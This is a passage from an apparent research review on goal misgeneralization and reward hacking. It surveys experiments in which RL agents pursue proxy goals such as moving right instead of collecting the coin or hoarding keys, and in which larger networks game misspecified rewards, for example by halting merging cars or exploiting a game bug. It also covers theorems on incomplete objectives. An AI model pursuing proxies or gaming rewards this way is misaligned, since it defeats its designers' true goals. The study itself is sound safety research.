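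With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, tanh units, a common type, gave a built-in penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. Almost linear units gave a penalty of about 0.005, and the reliance nearly disappeared. The theorem doesn't cover networks that adjust their hidden units, as ordinary networks do. But a two-layer network of this kind also relied on the shortcut, without any explicit penalty, when trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

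### What a network loses when it shrinks

Engineers often compress networks by removing most of their weights, which is called pruning. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that pruned networks keep nearly all their overall accuracy but do worse on difficult examples and corrupted images.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied how compression affects the groups in CelebA. Removing 95% of the weights during training reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The new mistakes were unevenly distributed, and the researchers conclude that compression makes existing bias worse. The table below converts the relative changes they reported into approximate error rates.

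| Mistake | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls a non-blond person blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Calls a blond person non-blond | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |

The largest relative increase in error rate, about 50%, was for non-blond men whom the network called blond. A network that relied more on gender would have made this error less often and would also have missed fewer blond women, but both error rates rose. The figures fit a general loss of skill at recognising hair colour better than they fit greater reliance on gender.

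A network that is easy to compress need not depend on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the same number of parameters at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In one dataset, a bright digit matched the label in 97.5% of the training images, while a dimmer digit always matched it. Networks trained at high learning rates relied more on the dim digit and kept more of their accuracy after pruning.

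The number of parameters updated in training can also matter. *Belief-Sim* (2026) examined language models that simulate how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. On one dataset, removing a shortcut changed 11% of a Qwen model's answers when the researchers had fine-tuned all its weights, but none when they had trained only the final part. Most of the other differences were small.

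### Vision-language models of different sizes

Models that answer questions about images learn from such varied data that nobody can list their shortcuts in advance. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They picked out those that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. They then generated images with and without each feature, and kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

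The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 such patterns, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones. The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier. All of them scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original images, and the best reached 37.9%. Two families included open models of different sizes:

| Model | Original images | Synthetic images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
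|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The larger Llama model was better at ordinary questions but worse when a feature was misleading. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on the original images and no better on the synthetic ones. The differences on the original images amount to eight questions for Llama and five for Qwen, so they are weak evidence of any trend. The benchmark is also harder for models that make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original images, below GPT-4o mini's 21.8%, but 47.0% on the synthetic images, above GPT-4o mini's 23.4%.

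A lack of parameters does not seem to be the main problem. Telling the 11-billion-parameter Llama model to watch for misleading features raised its score on the original images from 35.5% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning it on synthetic examples raised its accuracy on patterns it had not seen before from 41.6% to 80.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. It may have learned partly to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data but is usually right elsewhere.

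In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models in four families, with about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. They divided standard benchmarks into types of question and compared every pair of models within a family on each type. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In the three families with at least three sizes, the smallest model beat the largest by this margin in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In the fourth family, which had only two models, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model by this margin in 20 of 222 comparisons.

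Some of the reversals were large. On image jigsaws, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 84%, while a 30-billion-parameter one scored 60%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which is another reason not to rely on total parameter counts. But the 4-billion-parameter model also beat a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters, by 22 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more easily distracted by plausible wrong answers, but they did not test for shortcuts. The models in a family also differed in their training data and sometimes in other components. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text. On 115 problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Because these are problems that show the reversal, they can't be used to estimate how common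 it is.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older test that does involve a shortcut. In this task, called hindsight neglect, a language model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone pays $10 for a one-in-ten chance of $50 and wins. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses $5 on average. The model first sees examples with correct answers, but in all of them the good bets won and the bad ones lost. Small models guess at random. Models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations do worse than random, apparently because they are good enough to pick up the misleading pattern. Saxena and colleagues note that when other researchers tested still larger models, many declines of this kind turned into improvements.

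### When added capacity removes a shortcut

More parameters can remove a shortcut if the smaller network couldn't learn the intended rule and training still penalises the shortcut's mistakes. In the orchard, this would require the smaller network to be unable to combine smell with firmness, and enough ripe green and unripe red fruit in training to make the combination worth learning. The larger network would also need enough training to learn to combine them, which should be easier if pretraining taught it about smell and firmness.

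A larger network will probably still judge ripeness by colour if the two always match in training, or if the smaller network could have learned the better rule but something other than limited capacity, such as a preference for simple rules, prevented it. The description-length theory likewise predicts that a network will switch rules after a certain number of examples, not at a certain number of parameters.

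Extra parameters can increase a network's reliance on the shortcut if they let it memorise exceptions that would have forced a smaller network to learn about ripeness. This is most likely when designers give those exceptions extra weight and train for a long time. Extra capacity can also let a network use a shortcut that a smaller one could not. For instance, if ripe fruit in the training orchard tended to grow on trees with a subtle pattern in their bark, only a fairly capable network could learn to use that pattern.

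## Which goals do reinforcement-learning agents take into new environments?

An agent, unlike a classifier, moves through an environment, so researchers can put a cue and the intended goal in different places and see which one it heads for. They have done this mostly in mazes and simple video games. Nearly all of these experiments vary what the agent encounters in training but keep its network the same, so they provide much more evidence about limits on data than about limits on what an agent can represent or compute.

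### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by reward. Their agents saw the pixels of a game screen and had no memory of earlier frames. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

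The training levels varied in almost every respect except the position of the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels led to a large improvement, which grew further when the researchers moved it more often.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and found that it collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, their agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

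Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary method, which compared the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 new ones. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right side of the level. A person then chose between them. This choice supplied the missing information, which was only one bit in this case, but the method first had to find the correct two candidates. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels.

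Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep using location as a proxy even when training penalises it.

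Another agent learned to value a means to its intended goal. It had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this proxy partly because agents come across keys more often than rewards.

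Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. A shield protects the agent from one collision and destroys the monster. In short episodes, monsters are always present, so an agent can score well by treating shields as valuable in themselves. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also encountered situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Episode length can therefore determine whether the training data contain evidence against a proxy.

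### Which part of the agent has the goal?

The CoinRun agent combined an actor, which chose its moves, with a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that it made no clear difference whether a coin was visible.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there. The actual actor went straight through in all 114 cases. Its behaviour fitted the goal "move right", while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall". Even if the critic had learned to assign a high value to the coin, the actor might still have pursued a different goal.

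In another maze experiment, this time without a positional cue, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the line was in its way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in simpler five-by-five mazes with redesigned objects. Trained agents in those mazes took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so they were clearly competent. Whether they were misgeneralizing depends on what their designers wanted, because the training rewards fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well.

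### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

In their definition of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a path τ is more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Each probability averages over many possible rewards R or devices d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ | R),

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ | d).

Here η is the probability of each reward or device before seeing the path τ. The probability of a reward R given the path is proportional to η(R) p(τ | R), so the same quantities show which goals are likely.

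The researchers checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. Paths that led to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 6.7% for paths that imitated a system that had memorised one route and wandered at random until it crossed that route.

This was an easy test because each possible goal was a single square and there were only a few hundred of them. In a game like CoinRun, it is hard to list the possible goals or estimate how likely each one is, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Langosco and colleagues didn't attempt it there and instead used experiments such as the permeable wall to choose between plausible goals. They also point out that systems of several agents don't fit neatly into either category.

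The result also depends on which devices the comparison includes. In the grid, a device had access only to the kind of square it was facing, while an agent had access to its position. Devices with access to their position might have explained some of the paths better. The formula for agents also allowed for mistakes only by letting them act at random some of the time. An agent that wants ripe fruit but sees only colour makes systematic mistakes, so the method could easily misclassify it as an agent that wants red fruit.

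### A hundred agents and their preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape. The three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave twelve possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

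They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each of these twelve agents for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents. For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

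Training had involved only one rewarding object at a time, so nothing in it required agents to have consistent preferences between pairs. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

An object that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right about which object was more popular 89.73% of the time on average. This average also includes 190 agents trained under other conditions, many with a second, worthless object in the maze. A single score per object therefore captures most of these agents' preferences, although this result doesn't show that the network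 calculates such a score.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. These findings and the yellow gem result don't support a general rule that networks prefer shape or colour. Which feature becomes the goal seems to depend on the particular features and how the network perceives them.

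Early goals also had a lasting effect on agents' preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, training on the first could stop the agent from learning to value the second goal's other features. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Since it already pursued red objects, it could earn most of the new reward without valuing crosses. Reversing the order of such a pair could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

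### Predicting a goal from a few variables

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten variables and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
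2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw, where w is the list of ten variables. The matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. Turn the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the simulated agent reaches a with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each of which increases P + τh(P). P is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which stops P from getting too close to 1.
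5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the current w.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference. These come to 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

If the maze contains only the goal, the simulated training stops once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A simplified example shows how this produces the patterns in the real agents. Suppose every feature starts at zero and learns equally fast, features don't affect one another, and 1/τ is 1.4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross then starts at 0.7, so training on it adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross.

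| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The early value for diamonds persists, red gets stronger, and crosses gain only half as much as they would have alone. The fitted matrix adds the differences between features. If we ignore the small starting values, about two-thirds of a red cross's value goes to its shape, compared with only 44% for a red diamond. This matches the preferences of the two real agents.

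The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases in the data used to fit it, or 79.0% if we ignore episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The table below gives a stricter test, on training histories not used for fitting. It shows the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Other histories of the same kinds | Two-stage histories, after fitting only to one-stage ones |
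|---|---:|---:|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly help predict its preferences, but the order of those goals adds little on average. The method works well for objects that combine a few simple features, but may not work for goals that are harder to break down into such features. Every agent had the same network design, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so the results don't show how much agents with identical histories would differ.

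### Rare levels that separate the goals

Despite CoinRun's 2%, a few good examples may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training can neglect such examples. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal.

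Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always heads for that corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average score is within 0.02 points of the best, it can stop at this one. In a new environment where the cheese is always elsewhere, the same mouse could score almost nothing.

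Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the proportion of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no more than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, then some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after training. The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that gradient descent will produce it.

They propose choosing levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score on a level. An opponent picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent is trained to make that regret small. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the opponent would give it mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If training brings the worst regret to within ε of its lowest possible value, and the agent can see the whole level, then its average score on any mixture of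 those levels is within ε of the best possible. This is because an agent that sees the whole level can follow a policy that is best on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The average regret on a mixture can't exceed the regret on the worst level, so it is at most ε.

The opponent's use of regret matters. When the researchers had it look for low scores instead, for most of the training mixtures they tried, it filled around 80% of its collection with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents learned very little from these mazes.

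### How well choosing by regret works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until the proportion was about 10% in the corner and keys mazes and about 1% in the dish maze, so 2% is not a general threshold.

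They compared this with two methods that approximate the ideal opponent. One keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also alters copies of those levels, for example by moving walls. In the corner maze, both methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL was reliable at every proportion of distinguishing levels above zero when it used the exact best score for each level.

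The best score is often unknown, so the methods estimate it from the highest score the agent has reached on that level. With keys and chests, an agent rarely does well by chance when there are only a few chests, so the estimate was too low and the most useful levels appeared to have little regret. As a result, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The methods also can't repeat a kind of level they have never seen. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy distinguishing levels but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. When it could move the cheese freely, it prevented misgeneralization even if the original levels contained no distinguishing ones. However, someone has to decide that the cheese's position can change, and the reward has to be right in those unusual levels too.

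Longer training only partly substituted for the regret-based methods. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With lower proportions, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### What these experiments show about capacity

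The clearest result is that training data affects which goals agents pursue. Agents with the same network design pursued different goals when researchers moved coins, added levels that distinguished between goals, or changed the order of two goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied how easily the network could detect a proxy. Their agents saw the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and one or more identical grids marking the dish. With one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when levels that distinguished the cheese from the dish were rare. With extra copies of the dish grid, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. The availability effect found in image classifiers therefore also influenced where these agents went.

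If the agent can use only a restricted set of policies, the paper's guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest worst-case regret that any of those policies can achieve, minus the lowest regret any of them can achieve in the new environment. The paper uses this result for agents that can't see everything, but it should apply equally to networks too small to represent every policy.

Suppose an orchard agent can respond only to colour and can't tell which of two orchards it is in. Red fruit is ripe nine times in ten in the first orchard, and green fruit is in the second. Eating red fruit earns 0.4 points per fruit in the first orchard and loses 0.4 in the second. To minimise its worst regret, the agent has to treat both colours alike, for instance by eating nothing, which leaves it 0.4 points short in either orchard. If it then meets only the first orchard, g is 0.4, and the theorem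 guarantees no more than the agent would get by eating nothing. Choosing levels by regret can't fix this, because the agent still can't tell the orchards apart.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, come closer to measuring capacity. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner trades regret against a measure of a policy's complexity called the local learning coefficient, λ. After n episodes, and with a weighting constant set to 1, it favours policies for which

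nG + λ ln n

is small, where G is average regret. If a complex policy has 0.01 less regret than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher, the learner should switch to it after about 9,100 episodes.

They tested the idea on a network trained by ordinary methods, in a maze where the cheese was in the top left corner about a third of the time and could be anywhere the rest of the time. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. This supports the idea that agents learn simple proxies before more complex goals, but the experiment tracked complexity during training and did not limit it.

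### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary a network's size, memory or planning depth while measuring which goal it learns. The experiments with simulated birds did vary planning depth, but the researchers chose the birds' goals.

A suitable experiment could use objects that give a reward only if their two marks match, while colour predicts the reward in 90%, 99% or all of the training levels. The researchers would train networks of several sizes, each from several random starts, and then have them choose between an object with the colour that predicted reward and one with matching marks. Scores like those of Brown and Young would measure how strongly each agent pursued each feature.

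Each size of network would also need training on levels where colour is useless. If a small network learns to use the marks there but follows colour when both are available, it can represent the intended goal. If it can't learn to use the marks, its size is a plausible explanation for the proxy. The researchers should compare networks at the same training score as well as after the same number of steps. Otherwise a larger network might seem to have a different goal only because it had reached a later stage of training, like the stages Elliott and colleagues observed.

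Memory and planning need separate versions of the experiment. To test memory, researchers could put a sign at the start of each maze showing which marks will be rewarding, and vary how much the network can carry forward from step to step. To test planning, they could vary how many moves the agent looks ahead, during training and afterwards. Changing the number of moves only after training might alter the agent's behaviour without altering its goal. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans with a biased model of reward and would pursue the wrong goal more competently if it could predict the world better.

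If limited network size keeps agents using colour as a proxy, they should switch to the marks at roughly the size where networks first learn the marks on their own. If limited data is the main cause, the switch should depend mostly on how many levels distinguish colour from marks.

The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Five network sizes, four amounts of memory, four proportions of distinguishing levels and five random starts make 400 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed 40 minutes for an ordinary run in their simpler mazes. At that rate, the 400 runs would take about 270 hours on one graphics processor, although the larger networks would take longer. Their main experiments took 1,200 hours.

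Repeating the runs with levels chosen by regret would also be worthwhile, and would put extra weight on rare levels. Similar reweighting led large image classifiers to memorise exceptions, and a large agent might likewise memorise the levels in the collection and keep following colour everywhere else. ACCEL's altered copies of levels should make memorising harder, because the agent would keep encountering new versions of the same exception.

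## What happens to a proxy goal when the agent becomes more capable?

Two earlier cases suggest that a proxy goal that worked well under an agent's limits can stop working well when one of those limits is lifted. The robot that wrongly believed cleaning destroys dirt cleaned well only until it learned the truth, and the simulated bird's best internal reward no longer helped once the bird could plan eight steps ahead.

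Most research on this question studies goals that a designer wrote down or trained separately, so strictly speaking it is about reward hacking. But the theorems don't depend on where the goal came from, so they also apply to a learned goal, provided the agent looks for ways to maximise it.

### When the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world until its score approaches the highest feasible value.

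If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources for something its goal includes.

The main theorem gives conditions under which this is arbitrarily bad for the person. Suppose that for every u, the set of feasible states that give the person a utility of at least u is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u to the person. Then optimizing any goal that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

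The proof starts from compactness, which guarantees that one of the acceptable states scores highest among them on the robot's goal. The robot can still raise its score from there by trading a little of an omitted attribute for a little of a mentioned one. No acceptable state scores that high, so any robot that reaches the new score is in an unacceptable state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is some incomplete goal that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

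Suppose the orchard's owner cares about fruit and soil fertility, which together can't exceed 10 units. The first 5 units of each are worth 2 points apiece to the owner, and each further unit is worth 1 point. The agent's goal includes only fruit.

| Units moved from soil to fruit | Fruit | Soil | Owner's utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 13 | 15 | −5 | 10 |

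An agent that could move only three units would give the owner the best possible result. One that could move more than six would leave the owner worse off than before, and each further unit would lower the owner's result by another point.

Both conditions of the theorem matter. If every unit were worth 1 point at any level, moving units would never change the total. If soil fertility couldn't go below zero, the owner's utility would never fall below 15, a modest loss.

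The designer could also revise the goal as the world changes. In the example, it makes sense to reward fruit only until both attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a goal made up of the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, leads to improvement close to the current state. This holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Greater capability makes the second condition harder to meet, because a faster agent takes less time to leave the region where the goal leads to improvement.

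### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information about the designer's true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

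A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces these reference points with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is then roughly the share of people's achievements that the agent undoes.

The argument is easiest to follow in the first paper's simplified case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Nothing else is known about an outcome, so the designer can't tell in advance which ones the agent will be able to bring about.

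Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome 90% of the time.

1. Sort all the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. This gives each outcome the right chance of being attainable.
2. A capable agent finds out which group is attainable and brings about the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy therefore has to get a million favourites right, one for each group.
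3. If the proxy contained no information about the true reward, each favourite would be safe with probability 0.001. Raising this to 0.9 takes at least 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits. (This is the KL divergence between the two probabilities.)
4. The safety of each outcome is independent of the others, so information about one group's favourite is no help with another's. The bits for all the groups add up.
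5. Because KL divergence is convex, the designer can't save bits by getting some groups right more often and others less often. The total is at least 8.5 million bits.

The general theorem has the same form. If V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an uninformed goal, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here r* is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. The KL divergence is again between two yes-or-no probabilities.

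In the example, 8.5 million bits is only about a megabyte, so the theorem alone doesn't make a safe goal impractical. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound is on the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. A single group would require a terabyte only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

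The bound also depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and argue that the number of bits stays large if either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. However, a broad group such as "the orchard stays much as it was" may nearly always contain something attainable. In that case p is close to 1 and the bound is small.

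The theorem also assumes that the goal is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them, and that the agent maximises it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose weights are frozen after training does not explicitly maximise such a goal.

### Why a weaker agent can still benefit

The same paper shows that limiting the agent can make an imperfect goal useful. The limited agent chooses among policies using the free-energy formula, with expected proxy reward as the utility and λ in place of β. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the average covariance, under the default, between a policy's proxy reward and its true reward. So a little optimisation helps if policies with higher true rewards tend to have higher proxy rewards.

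Marklund and colleagues use this to prove that some proxy and some positive λ give better results than the default, however few bits the designer can communicate. The theorem requires that the default policies differ in how good they really are. It doesn't apply to every proxy, because the proof constructs a suitable one by adding independent noise to the true reward. A proxy with systematic errors might do harm from the start.

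Suppose the orchard agent's reward comes from a colour sensor. By default, it leaves the fruit alone 49.95% of the time, eats red fruit 49.95% of the time, and sprays everything with a red dye that kills the trees 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these plans are 0, 1 and 3, and their true values are 0, 1 and −10.

| λ | Chance of using the dye | Proxy reward | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
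| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.84 | −3.81 |
| 5 | 98% | 2.96 | −9.75 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, with no sign of when the true value starts to fall. The dye has little effect on a weak optimiser's behaviour because it is so rare under the default, but it dominates the behaviour of a strong one.

### Sudden changes in simulated agents

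In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards, trained networks of different sizes on them, and measured a separate true reward. The tasks were simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, plus the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases it fell abruptly, and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

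In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the cars before they merged. For example, if 20 cars on the highway and one joining car are all travelling at 20 metres per second, stopping the joining car might let the others speed up to 25. The average speed would then rise from 20 to 23.8, but the stopped car would never finish its journey.

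In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but caused political damage, an attribute that the proxy omitted, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The larger networks did well on health and the economy, so whether they did well overall depends on how much weight the true reward gives to politics.

Greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start.

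Pan and colleagues also relaxed other limits. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward in an Atari task. More precise control of acceleration lowered it in the traffic task, and more testing for infection tended to lower it slightly in the pandemic task. In the last two cases the proxy reward hardly changed. An agent can therefore do worse by its designer's standards without getting noticeably better at its proxy. This is presumably because many policies earn similar proxy rewards, and relaxing a limit lets the agent reach some with a lower true reward.

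Most of the proxies remained positively correlated with the true reward even where reward hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the harmful policies by comparing them with a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Reward models as goals of adjustable size

In these simulations, the researchers changed the agent's capacity and kept the proxy fixed. With a reward model, researchers can change the proxy's capacity instead. A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Its score is the reward for a second network, the policy. Because the two networks are separate, researchers can enlarge either one without changing the other.

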